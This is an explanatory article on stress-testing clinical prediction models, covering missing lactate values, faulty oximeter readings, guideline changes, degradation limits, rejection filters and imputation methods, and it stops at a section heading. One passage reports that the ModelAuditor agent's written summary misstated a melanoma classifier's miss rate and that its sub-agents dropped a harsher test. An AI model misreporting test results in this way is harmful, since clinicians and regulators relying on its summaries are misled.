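# Testing medical AI against missing data, measurement noise and changing clinical practice, and setting the performance loss acceptable for approval

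## What is tested and what has to be decided

Robustness testing of medical AI measures how well a model keeps its performance when its inputs or conditions of use differ from those during development. Developers usually judge a model on clean, recent data, but hospitals run it on records with empty fields and readings from faulty sensors, and their clinicians change how they test and treat patients from year to year. A regulator deciding whether a manufacturer may sell the model, or a hospital deciding whether to use it, needs to know how far performance will fall under those conditions and whether the remaining performance is good enough.

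### From patient record to flag

Most of these models are clinical prediction models, which use a patient's hospital records to estimate the probability of an event, such as having a disease now or developing one within a stated time. The inputs may be laboratory values, vital signs, a heart trace or a scan, and the model may be a short regression equation or a large neural network. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a regression that predicts the risk of a permanent stoma after surgery for colon cancer, and a deep learning model that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from traces taken while the rhythm was normal. Language models that read or write clinical text produce words instead of a probability, but gaps, errors and changed habits in the record affect them too.

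The model's score is a probability, and to act on it staff need a decision cut-off, the score above which the model flags a patient. ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, often runs with a cut-off of 10%. Surgeons would plan advanced surgery for a woman whose score is above 10% and conservative surgery for a woman whose score is below it. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the cut-off is a medical choice, because it depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to operate too extensively on a benign tumour.

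Sepsis is a misdirected response to infection that can quickly shut down vital organs. In a hypothetical example, developers test a sepsis alert on 5,000 hospital admissions, 500 of them with sepsis, and find a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80%.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 425 | 75 | 500 |
| No sepsis | 900 | 3,600 | 4,500 |
| Total | 1,325 | 3,675 | 5,000 |

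Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition that the model flags, here 425 of 500. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition that the model does not flag, here 3,600 of 4,500. Only about one flag in three is correct (425 of 1,325), and ward staff would notice this long before they saw the sensitivity or specificity.

Sensitivity and specificity are both measured at a single cut-off, and lowering it raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) covers all cut-offs. It is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. ADNEX reached 0.91 in a test on 894 women. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a model can have a high AUROC even if its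 probabilities are badly wrong. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but no woman would then reach the 10% cut-off.

That division would destroy calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which outcomes occur. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 go on to have the event. Calibration can also fail in only part of the risk range. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) tested a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack that had a respectable AUROC of 0.81. Its predictions were accurate up to a risk of about 15% but too high above 20%. A tester who records only the AUROC would miss both faults, and many testers do little more. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a 2026 review of models for sepsis after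 abdominal surgery, found an explicit calibration analysis in 9 of 45 studies.

### What a good result on held-out data leaves open

Developers commonly train a model on a random part of their data and score it on the rest. Both parts come from the same hospitals, machines and years, and reflect the same clinical habits. A good score therefore supports only the prediction that the model will do about as well on similar patients whose records are produced in the same way. Any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is later used on is called a dataset shift. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* describes this formally as a change in the joint probability distribution of inputs and outcomes.

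The held-out score cannot even distinguish models that will cope with such a shift from those that will not. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, using a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from the records of 703,782 US Department of Veterans Affairs patients. They trained 15 versions, with five random starting points for each of three types of neural network. On held-out data the versions were nearly indistinguishable, scoring between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure that combines the share of cases found with the share of alerts that are correct.

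The researchers then altered the test records, first by moving every patient's data to a different time of day and then by also removing the blood tests not directly relevant to diagnosing kidney injury. Neither change affected whether a patient developed the injury, yet performance fell and the versions' results differed more, most of all after both changes. Two versions that differed only in their random starting point reacted very differently, and most of the decisions that changed in one did not change in the other. The models had partly learned the hospitals' routine of drawing blood from most patients in the morning and from the sicker ones again later, and how much each version relied on that routine depended on chance in training.

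The data had been heavily altered for privacy, so a hospital can learn little from the size of the loss. But D'Amour and colleagues conclude from the spread that a stress-test result describes one trained model, not the design behind it. A manufacturer who retrains a model, even with the same code and data, therefore has to test the new model.

### Three conditions

**Missing data.** A missingness shift is a change in which values are absent or in why they are absent. For example, suppose doctors in the development data mostly skipped the lactate test, a blood test that helps to reveal sepsis, for patients they thought were well. The model may have learned to treat a missing lactate value as a good sign. That would be wrong for a patient with confusion and a slight fever whose doctor didn't order the test because they suspected a stroke.

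Models rely on such traces of clinical judgement to very different degrees. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) collects results for two versions of a sepsis model from Epic, a US supplier of health-record software. The early version had an AUROC of 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Excluding predictions made after the first sign of treatment planning lowered this to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. A similar restriction lowered the AUROC of an updated version only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Yang and colleagues warn against treating the drop as a direct measure of dependence on clinicians, since the restriction also changes which patients remain and how common sepsis is among them. The difference between the two versions is still reason enough to test each new version.

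**Measurement noise.** A pulse oximeter, the clip that reads blood oxygen through a fingertip, slips halfway off, and the monitor records a low saturation for a patient who is breathing well. Unlike the missing lactate, this fault puts a plausible but false number in the record.

**Practice change.** Clinicians change over time how they test, treat, define or record disease. The international sepsis guidelines published in March 2026 contain 129 statements, 46 of them on matters that the 2021 edition had not addressed, according to *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026) from the US-based Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM). The Austrian society for anaesthesiology and intensive care (ÖGARI) summarises the advice in *Neue internationale Empfehlungen nehmen die gesamte Versorgungskette in den Blick* (2026). When staff suspect sepsis, they should measure lactate and take blood cultures. They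 should give antibiotics within an hour if possible when sepsis is probable or the patient is in shock, and within three hours when sepsis was at first only possible but the suspicion has grown stronger. Suppose a hospital had previously tested fewer patients and treated them later. Once it follows this advice, a lactate order no longer marks the patients who most worried the doctors, so the same model input has a different meaning even though the patients have not changed. Earlier antibiotics also alter the course of the illness that the model is supposed to predict.

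The three conditions overlap. When a guideline makes lactate tests routine, fields that used to be empty are filled, so the change in practice also changes which data are missing. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses the term "clinical presence shift" for changes in practice that alter what staff record and when. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that different kinds of shift occur together more often than alone. If so, tests that worsen one condition at a time will miss some of the combinations that occur in hospitals.

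### Where the three conditions sit in the research

"Robustness" has had many meanings in medical AI. Balendran, Beji and colleagues sorted them into eight concepts in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025). They drew on 274 publications and counted 526 combinations of medical specialty, data type, model type and robustness concept.

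| Concept | What varies | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input perturbations and alterations | Unintended errors in acquiring, measuring or processing the input | 142 | 27% |
| External data and domain shift | Population, care setting, equipment or task | 110 | 21% |
| Model specification and learning | Choices made in building and training | 81 | 15% |
| Feature extraction and selection | Which features the model uses, and how stable they are | 60 | 11% |
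| Label noise | Errors in the outcomes used for training | 57 | 11% |
| Adversarial attacks | Deliberate alterations meant to change the prediction | 40 | 8% |
| Missing data | Part of the input is absent | 21 | 4% |
| Imbalanced data | One outcome is much rarer than the other | 15 | 3% |

Measurement noise belongs to the first and most studied concept. Missing data has its own row but very little research, although its share of the research rises to 20% among models built on clinical records. Changes in clinical practice have no row and fall mostly under external data and domain shift. The review's examples there compare patient groups, care settings and scanners, and none follows a single hospital through a change of guideline. When clinicians redefine a disease, the labels change too.

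These shares reflect the search terms as much as the field itself. Balendran and colleagues searched in March 2023, mostly for work that used the words "robust", "noise" or "perturbation", so they could easily have missed research on the same problems under names such as "drift".

### Stress tests, external validation and attacks

D'Amour and colleagues use "stress test" for any evaluation on specially designed inputs, including comparisons between patient groups. For approval, it is more useful to define a stress test narrowly, as an evaluation that deliberately worsens one or more input conditions by a stated amount, for example by deleting the lactate value from 30% of records.

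External validation means running the model, unchanged, on data that played no part in its development, typically from another hospital. It is the better-known check but is still uncommon. In *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025) found that 84 of 572 intensive-care models had been externally validated. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) put the share below 4% in leading medical informatics journals over 13 years. Where Rockenschaub and colleagues could compare results, the AUROC was 0.037 lower on average at the new hospitals. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half the cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%.

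Such a figure measures a real loss but doesn't identify its cause. The second hospital has different patients, devices and habits all at once, so a loss of 0.05 could come from missing tests or from sicker patients. Nor does it show how the model will perform under next year's guideline. A stress test isolates the cause by imitating a specific condition, but the imitation may be poor. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compared stress tests of medical image classifiers with real changes of scanner and of patients' recorded sex. In one set of comparisons, even the most accurate method predicted the direction of the real change in only 83% of combinations of model and shift. An approval file therefore needs both stress tests and results from other hospitals.

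An adversarial attack differs from a stress test in intent. The attacker searches for a change to the input that will alter the model's answer, often one too small for a person to see, whereas a stress test covers faults that nobody intends, such as a slipped oximeter. Balendran and colleagues note that developers and validators usually create adversarial inputs themselves and that patients and clinicians do not encounter them in ordinary care. Resistance to attack is a security question, and a model that resists attacks could still fail when the lactate value is missing.

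### Two decisions

The first decision is which conditions to test. No list covers everything, and passing one test is weak evidence that a model will pass another. D'Amour and colleagues ran 100 versions of a language model through a dozen stress tests and found that results on different tests were mostly weakly related. The choice of conditions has to come from people who know the place where the model will run, including which medical tests doctors there leave out and which sensors slip.

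The second is how much loss to accept. Degradation is the difference between a model's performance under reference conditions and its performance under stress. Suppose the developers of the invented sepsis alert delete every lactate value and rerun the alert on the 5,000 admissions. It now flags 400 of the 500 patients with sepsis, 25 fewer than before. Sensitivity has dropped from 85% to 80%, a degradation of 5 percentage points.

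The tester can judge that result against two thresholds. The degradation limit is the largest degradation accepted for approval. The tester sets it before running the test, because anyone who has seen the result can choose a limit to fit it. The performance floor is the lowest absolute performance accepted under any tested condition, whatever the starting level. A model can meet one threshold and fail the other. Suppose the limit is 5 points and the floor is 80%. A model that drops from 82% to 78% is within the limit but below the floor. One that drops from 95% to 85% stays above the floor but exceeds the limit, and its users lose much of the performance they were promised.

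Choosing the limit is harder, because a loss on one measure usually comes with a gain on another. Deleting the lactate values might lower patients' scores generally, raising the alert's specificity from 80% to 84% but reducing its sensitivity. The alert would then give 180 fewer false alarms but miss 25 more patients with sepsis, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable.

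## Writing the test plan

A test plan records which conditions the tester will worsen, by how much, and how much performance loss would fail the model. The tester finishes the plan before running the first stress test. Each step in writing the plan depends on the one before it. For example, the tester must know where the model will be used to choose realistic severity levels.

### From the intended use to a list of tests

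The plan opens with the model's intended use, which covers the patients it scores, the data it uses, the devices that supply the data, and what staff do with the result. The hypothetical sepsis alert might score adults on general wards every hour using vital signs and blood tests, and a nurse might go to the bedside after each flag.

These details determine which tests make sense. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness under the EU's AI Act, compares two studies of image classifiers that detect disease. In one, the researchers tested for deliberate tampering by altering images and measuring how often the model misclassified them as a result. In the other, the researchers had trained a tuberculosis model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China. They expected it to perform worse on a different population, so they tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both teams compared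 the AUROC before and after the change in images, but a good result in one study is no evidence about the risk examined in the other.

In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) turn this dependence into a method. Foundation models are large models trained on broad data that users can apply to many tasks, so no single set of tests would suit every task. For each task, they propose a robustness specification, which lists the conditions to test. It is based on the mechanism that degrades the data and the performance metric that has to hold up against it. An entry for the sepsis alert could read "lactate result arrives late or not at all; sensitivity at the shipped cut-off".

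Xian and colleagues contrast two ways of making test inputs. In a threat-based test, the tester searches for any change that breaks the model within a set mathematical distance, such as a maximum number of edited characters in a clinical note. In a priority-based test, the tester makes changes that occur in practice, such as misspelt medical terms or common scanner artefacts. Xian and colleagues consider the priority-based approach sufficient for efficient testing, because threat-based searches cover many inputs that no hospital would produce.

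They give two example specifications, one with nine entries for a pharmacy chatbot and one with ten for software that drafts reports on MRI scans. The chatbot's list includes partly missing patient information, typing errors and questions about drugs that don't exist. Most entries are still too vague to test. "Common imaging artifacts", for example, has no amount or metric, so a tester would have to add both.

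The same article surveys the robustness evidence for more than 50 biomedical foundation models. Some models had several kinds.

| Robustness evidence | Share of models |
|---|---|
| None | 31.4% |
| Consistent performance across several datasets | 33.3% |
| Test on data from external sites | 9.8% |
| Test on shifted data | 5.9% |
| Test on synthetic data | 3.9% |

The last row represents about two models. Consistent performance across datasets is the most common evidence, but Xian and colleagues point out that the relationship between the datasets is generally unknown. If they all come from similar hospitals, consistent results are weak evidence of how a model will perform at a hospital unlike them.

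### Listing the faults

To fill in the specification, the tester can follow the data from the patient to the decision and ask what could fail at each step. Engineers call this failure mode and effects analysis. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi borrow a version of it from radiotherapy, where clinics have long run complicated and dangerous machines safely, in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (2024). For the sepsis alert, the steps would include the nurse attaching the oximeter, the laboratory measuring lactate, and the software copying both results into the record.

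Some faults start in that software. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists timeouts and changes in data format among them. If the laboratory renames its lactate field, the alert may receive an empty value for every patient, even though the doctors ordered the test and can read the result on their own screens.

The list should also cover conditions that arise in normal operation, such as a lactate field left empty because the doctor saw no need for the test. The US Food and Drug Administration's non-binding draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), quotes a 1996 rule under which manufacturers are expected to identify hazards "in both normal and fault conditions".

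No single group sees all of these problems. According to Balendran and colleagues, patients mostly encounter faults in how staff take measurements, operators and clinicians encounter mismatches between a model and their hospital, and developers see the effects of modelling choices. A list of problems written by developers alone will therefore include few measurement faults, such as slipped oximeters.

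### Ranking by likelihood and harm

The list will soon be longer than anyone can test. Mercolli and colleagues rank it by scoring each fault from 1 to 10 on occurrence (O), severity (S) and lack of detectability (D), and multiplying the scores:

Risk priority number = O × S × D

An occurrence score of 1 means the fault's frequency is below 0.01%, and a score of 10 means it is above 5%. A detectability score of 10 means staff notice the fault in at most 20% of cases. In their example of an AI system that finds tumours on scans, a lack of model robustness scores 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, improper input scores 2 × 5 × 3 = 30, and a hardware failure scores 1 × 5 × 1 = 5.

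The score of 240 is high partly because the hospital in Mercolli and colleagues' example knows nothing about the model's robustness, so they assume the worst. For that reason, they want manufacturers to share their test results. The score of 30 for improper input is based on the expectation that staff will spot the faulty output fairly easily, which would not hold for a slipped oximeter. With invented scores, a missing lactate value might get 10 × 6 × 2 = 120, since it happens constantly but anyone can see the empty field. A false oxygen reading might get 5 × 6 × 9 = 270, since it is rarer but looks like any other reading.

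It is safer to test every fault with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product of its ratings, because multiplying can give a dangerous fault a low score. A rare fault that could kill but is fairly visible might score only 1 × 10 × 3 = 30.

Hospital records can replace some of the guesswork about how often hazards occur. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) studied the AI Clinician, a research system that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Using expert opinion and the literature, they defined four dangerous decisions, such as giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure. They then counted how often the patient conditions behind each decision arose in an intensive-care database. Blood pressure was low at 29,089 of 984,269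 decision points (about 3%), but blood pressure and central venous pressure were both low at only 661.

The AI Clinician made fewer dangerous decisions than human clinicians in three of the four scenarios. The difference was not statistically significant in the scenario with 661 decision points. A tester who ranks a rare hazard highly may therefore have to collect extra cases of it. *State of the AI*, an account of one institution's in-house radiology software, describes how monitoring after launch can correct the first estimates.

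### Mild, expected and severe

Each fault that survives the ranking needs severity levels. A single level shows only whether the model passes there, while three give an idea of where it starts to fail. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), a pre-registered simulation study, fixed such a ladder in advance by setting one property of its artificial data to 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. With simulated patients the researchers could choose any steps they liked. For a device, the steps should come from field records. The sepsis alert's plan might look like this, with all figures invented:

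| Fault | Source of the levels | Mild | Expected | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate value absent | Two years of empty-field logs | 20% of records (best month) | 30% (average month) | 60% (worst month) |
| Oximeter reads falsely low | Device specification and spot checks by nurses | 1% of readings | 3% | 10% |
| More lactate orders under a new protocol | Order counts before and after past protocol changes | 5 points more patients tested | 15 points | 40 points |

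If the alert performs acceptably with 30% of lactate values missing but not with 60%, the hospital can still use it and switch it off when the laboratory analyser breaks down. Logs are reliable for counting empty fields but not for detecting false readings, so the second row uses the device specification and nurses' checks on a sample of patients.

When clinicians disagree on where a problem begins, a tester can repeat the analysis across a range of thresholds, provided the plan lists the whole range in advance. Festor and colleagues did this for low blood pressure, for which doctors have no clear threshold.

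### Locking the model and the criteria

Next, the manufacturer locks the trained model, the code that prepares its inputs, any filter that rejects inputs, and the decision cut-off. D'Amour and colleagues' kidney models showed that even after a routine retraining, test results may no longer apply to the product. The FDA draft asks manufacturers to report any difference between the tested and released versions and to assess its effect on safety.

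The test plan needs to lock the cut-off because changing it can hide a loss of performance. A tester who lowered it after deleting the lactate values could probably bring the invented alert's sensitivity back from 80% to 85%, but with more false alarms. That result would be misleading because nobody on a real ward will adjust the cut-off when the analyser fails.

Developers may clean their training data, but the FDA draft calls for processing test data only in ways that match real use. If developers drop incomplete records from the test set, they can't measure how well the model handles missing data.

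For every condition, the plan then names the metric, the degradation limit, the performance floor, the number of patients and the statistical method, including how confidence intervals will affect the decision. In its draft, the FDA asks for success criteria with a clinical justification, for example from earlier studies. It also asks how the analysis will account for multiple comparisons, since a few of several dozen tests will pass or fail by chance. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* gives an example of fixed criteria for a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from photographs of the eye. The trial required sensitivity above 85% and specificity above 82.5%, and the system reached 87.2% and 90.7%.

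The plan should require a device to pass under each condition separately, because pooled results can hide a failure. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) gives an example, although it tests statistical methods for evaluating pathology AI and not a device. It applied eight stress conditions, fixed in advance, to two statistical models. The 16 results together met the pre-specified criterion, but under one condition both models' uncertainty intervals missed the true value every time. A sepsis alert could likewise pass on average but fail whenever the lactate measurement is missing.

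### The input-quality filter

Both specifications from Xian and colleagues allow the software to refuse a task when the information or image is too poor. Refusing can protect a patient from a bad prediction, but it also removes that patient from the accuracy figures, and poor inputs often come from patients who are hard to diagnose.

The FDA draft uses two hypothetical devices, A and B, to show how rejecting images can make a device look more accurate. Both detect a skin disease from phone photographs using the same diagnostic model, but A's filter rejects more images. Many of the photographs it rejects are good pictures of difficult cases, so A looks more accurate. A buyer who compared only the accuracy figures would choose A, and more patients would get no result.

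The FDA recommends reporting the share of rejected cases and then recalculating performance as if the model had got them all wrong. Suppose the sepsis alert's filter rejects 50 of the 500 patients with sepsis, and the alert catches 85% of the remaining 450. The manufacturer could still advertise a sensitivity of 85%. Counting the 50 as missed gives 0.85 × 450 / 500 = 76.5%, which is below a performance floor of 80%. If the alert would have caught all 50, sensitivity would be 86.5%. The tester can narrow that range by switching the filter off and scoring the rejected patients.

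The distortion grows as test conditions worsen. If severe noise makes the filter reject 150 of the 500 patients while the alert still catches 85% of the rest, the advertised sensitivity stays at 85%, but the worst-case figure, which counts rejected patients as missed, falls to 59.5%. The plan should therefore require reporting the share of patients rejected and the worst-case result at every severity level.

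Research on diabetic retinopathy suggests that the problem is common. Most of the studies in *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries*, a scoping review, excluded images that human graders considered ungradable. Such images are unlikely to be a random sample. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a field study in India, the human grader could not grade 50 of 686 eyes, and 21 of those 50 had cataracts. The AI system's own filter was too lenient and accepted 46 of the 50. A lenient filter rejects few images, but it lets the model grade images that a specialist cannot.

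How to count a patient whose data the AI rejects depends on what happens to that patient next. *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, an Australian study, specified in advance that ungradable images would count as positive, because national guidelines send those patients to a specialist. Under that rule, a rejected patient with the disease counts as detected and one without it counts as a false alarm. The rule would be wrong for a sepsis system that gives no alert when it rejects a record.

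Whether the plan counts rejected participants with the disease as missed cases can decide whether a device passes. In the pivotal trial, the system could use the images of 96.1% of participants. If it rejected people with and without the disease equally often, counting those with the disease as missed would lower its sensitivity to about 84%, just under the 85% it had to exceed.

### Faults that nobody listed

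A test plan based on foreseeable faults will miss unforeseen ones. Priority-based testing increases this risk because it deliberately leaves out unusual inputs that a threat-based search might find.

The history of the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web tool from MD Anderson Cancer Center that plans radiotherapy automatically, supports this objection. Experts had analysed the tool twice, listing 68 possible failures the first time and 290 the second. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) then asked four language models for more. The models suggested 190, of which the team kept 79 as new after removing duplicates and irrelevant items. Only three of these scored above 125, the threshold for high risk, and all three concerned people's roles, such as users skipping a safety check because they assume the software has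 done it.

Language models can add failures to a list that experts thought was complete, but they were much worse at ranking them. They gave the 79 failures an average risk priority number of 110, compared with 36 from the experts, so a team that relied on the models' scores would spend much of its time on minor faults.

An open-ended audit runs tests as well as suggesting them. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes ModelAuditor, a language-model agent that tests medical image classifiers. The user supplies a trained model and some sample images, and answers questions about where the model will be used. Two sub-agents then debate which metrics and image alterations fit that setting. The software runs hundreds of tests, and the agent writes a report. An audit takes under ten minutes and costs less than 50 US cents.

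Kuhn and Buettner tried the agent on a leading melanoma classifier, describing the planned use as rural clinics with smartphone cameras. Modest changes in brightness cut the classifier's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47, and it also did worse when the mole was small in the frame. On less tidy photographs from other hospitals, its AUROC fell by more than 15%. This supports the agent's choice of tests, although those photographs differed from the originals in many ways at once. The agent's written summary was less reliable. It gave the miss rate under typical clinic lighting as one in three melanomas, but at a sensitivity of 0.47 the classifier misses more than half.

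The debate also set the severity levels. In one case, the first sub-agent wanted only light image compression and the second wanted much heavier compression. They chose light compression and dropped the harsher test because the user had vaguely described the images as "roughly the same quality". A log of uploaded files would have shown which level to test.

ModelAuditor handles only images, chooses from a fixed catalogue of 22 alterations, and takes their ranges from published research. It can find a fault that a manufacturer overlooked, but only if one of these alterations exposes it. Kuhn and Buettner write that simulated shifts can never be exhaustive and that monitoring in use remains necessary. An agent that wrote its own alterations and drew their severity from hospital logs would answer the objection better.

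A limited audit takes little enough effort to run on every model, provided it is done before the lock and on development data. The tester adds any fault it finds to the list, with a rank and severity levels like the others. Kuhn and Buettner also retrained their models on the agent's advice and recovered 15–25% of the lost performance. A manufacturer who does this has a new model, which needs the full locked test on patients whose data were not used in the audit or the retraining. If a new fault is found after the lock, the tester can still examine it, but should report the result as unplanned and leave the limits unchanged.

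## Testing with missing data

The plan for the sepsis alert calls for tests with the lactate value missing from 20%, 30% and 60% of records. The performance loss depends not only on these rates but also on which patients lack the value and how the software handles an empty field, so a tester has to know why values go missing before deleting any.

### Three kinds of missingness

Statisticians usually sort missing values into three categories, according to what makes a value more or less likely to be missing. *Benchmarking missing-values approaches for predictive models on health databases* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) describes these categories.

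A value is *missing completely at random* when the chance of a gap does not depend on the patient, as when a laboratory drops a rack of blood tubes. It is *missing at random* when the chance depends only on other values in the record. For example, if nurses take a lactate sample from every patient with a low recorded blood pressure and from one in five of the rest, two patients with the same recorded pressure are equally likely to lack a result, however ill they are.

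All other gaps are *missing not at random*, meaning that the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself or on something nobody recorded. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the example of staff leaving out heart rates that are too low. A doctor who skips the lactate test because the patient looks well also creates this kind of gap, because the record has no field for that impression. Testers cannot tell from the data alone whether a gap depends on something unrecorded, so they have to ask the people who order the tests and fill in the record.

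### What an empty field reveals

Doctors order tests for a reason, so whether a test was ordered is itself evidence about the patient. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, whether the test was ordered was associated with survival over three years. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did.

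Sicker patients usually have fuller records. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) found that, in a sample of 10,000 anaesthesia patients, those with life-threatening disease had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy ones. But sicker patients can also have more missing data. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) reports that, among 678 accident victims at a trauma centre in Bordeaux, the entry for low blood oxygen was missing for 32.7% of the severely injured and 13.7% of the others. The article adds that staff may skip pulse oximetry in patients who seem stable, which would leave more gaps among the less severely injured.

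A tester should therefore compare outcomes between patients with and without each value in the hospital's own data, to see which group does better. *Multimodality Stacking with Blockwise missing values* (2026) includes this comparison for a study of cancer immunotherapy. For five data sources, survival did not differ significantly between patients with and without the data. For two others, it differed significantly overall but not among patients on the same line of treatment.

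### The lactate example

A hospital's doctors might order lactate more sparingly than in the test plan, measuring it in 80% of patients with sepsis and 20% of the others. If 10% of 5,000 admitted patients have sepsis, 400 of the 500 with sepsis and 900 of the 4,500 without it would have a lactate result.

Sepsis risk if measured = 400 / (400 + 900) = 30.8%

Sepsis risk if not measured = 100 / (100 + 3,600) = 2.7%

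A model that knew only whether a result existed, and never saw the number, would already have an AUROC of 0.80.

Now the hospital starts testing everyone, as it might under a new guideline. All 5,000 patients have a result and 500 of them have sepsis, so the risk among tested patients is now 10%. The model still gives each patient a risk of 30.8%, and so predicts about 1,540 cases of sepsis instead of 500. Its AUROC drops to 0.50 because every patient gets the same score, and a cut-off of 20% would flag them all. If the link to the laboratory failed instead, every patient would get a risk of 2.7% and the alert would never sound. A real model also uses vital signs and the lactate value itself, which would usually reduce these errors but not remove them.

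Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, simulated a similar change. He generated 20,000 artificial patients, about a third of whom had the outcome. The model's only measured input was missing for half of the patients, mostly those at lower risk, and a second input indicated whether it was present. He then applied the model to 20,000 new patients under different measurement practices.

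| Measurement in the new patients | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Same habits as in development | 0.699 |
| Everyone measured | 0.663 |
| A random half measured | 0.541 |
| Nobody measured | 0.500 |

A model built and tested on complete data also had an AUROC of 0.663. But measuring everyone had made the predicted risks 10 percentage points too high on average, which a tester who saw only the AUROC could miss.

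Groenwold also tried multiple imputation, which fills each gap with plausible values drawn from a statistical model. It kept an AUROC of 0.663 when a random half of the values was missing. That result overstates how well the method would work in practice, because the imputation used the outcome, which a hospital does not yet know when it needs a prediction.

A model can itself cause this kind of shift. Groenwold points out that doctors who learn that a cholesterol test matters for a risk score may start ordering it for different patients. He considers this more likely with a printed score chart than with software that reads the record in the background.

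### How models cope with a gap

Developers have five common ways to handle an empty field.

| Method | What happens when lactate is missing | Risk when missingness shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed imputation | The software enters a constant, such as the average lactate in the development data | A flexible model can learn to recognise the constant and treat it as a sign that nobody ordered the test |
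| Model-based imputation | The software estimates lactate from the patient's other values | The estimates become wrong if different patients now lack the test |
| Missingness indicator | An extra input records that the value is absent | The link between absence and disease can weaken or reverse |
| Trees that accept gaps | The model sends the patient down the branch that worked best in development | That branch may be wrong for the patients who now lack the test |
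| Separate model per pattern | The software uses a model trained on patients with the same fields filled | Each model has learned the risk of the patients who used to have that pattern |

Catoire and colleagues explain these risks by distinguishing two probabilities a model can estimate. The first is the risk given only the recorded values, and the second is the risk given those values and the pattern of gaps. In the lactate example, for a patient with no lactate result and no other data, the first is 10% and the second is 2.7%. Using the pattern makes predictions more accurate as long as doctors' habits stay the same. A correct estimate of the first probability would stay correct after a missingness shift, but it is harder to obtain because the untested patients' lactate values are unknown.

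Methods that use the pattern of missing values have done better in most comparisons. Perez-Lebel and colleagues compared 12 methods on 13 prediction tasks from four health databases and ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 12 (worst).

| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Trees that accept gaps | 4.3 |
| Average value, with indicator | 5.2 |
| Estimate from other fields, with indicator | 6.0 |
| Average value, no indicator | 7.5 |
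| Estimate from other fields, no indicator | 9.0 |

Two methods that each pooled 100 models did even better, with ranks of 2.6 and 2.8, but took roughly 100 times as long or more to train.

Later studies mostly agree. In *Imputation for prediction*, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) deleted 20% or 50% of values at random from 19 datasets and found that better imputation hardly helped the strongest model. Missingness indicators improved predictions even though these gaps carried no information. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) also found indicators generally best for predicting bloodstream infections caused by catheters in large veins. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data*, a simulation based on falls in older adults, is the exception, as it found no overall benefit from indicators. Its imputation of yes/no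 variables was only slightly better than guessing, which may have affected the result.

These rankings are a poor guide to how the methods will perform when the pattern of missing data changes. Perez-Lebel and colleagues trained and tested each method on the same database, so relying on local ordering habits could only help. They warn that such reliance may be fragile when those habits change, and the catheter study gives the same warning.

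Separate models per pattern are also hard to fit in practice, because 20 inputs that can each be missing produce more than a million patterns, and most of them will have few patients or none. In the Bordeaux data, Catoire and colleagues compared methods by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), for which lower is better. Separate models scored 0.165 overall and multiple imputation 0.228, but among the 15 patients who lacked both the oxygen and the blood-clotting entries, separate models did worse, scoring 0.343 against 0.236. Their overall advantage is also weak evidence, since giving every patient the average risk of 21.7% would have scored 0.170.

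Developers can also explicitly model clinicians' test-ordering habits. The neural network in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* predicts survival along with the time of the next blood test and which of 21 tests it will include. This made its survival predictions more robust to changes in ordering.

### The theory of missingness shift

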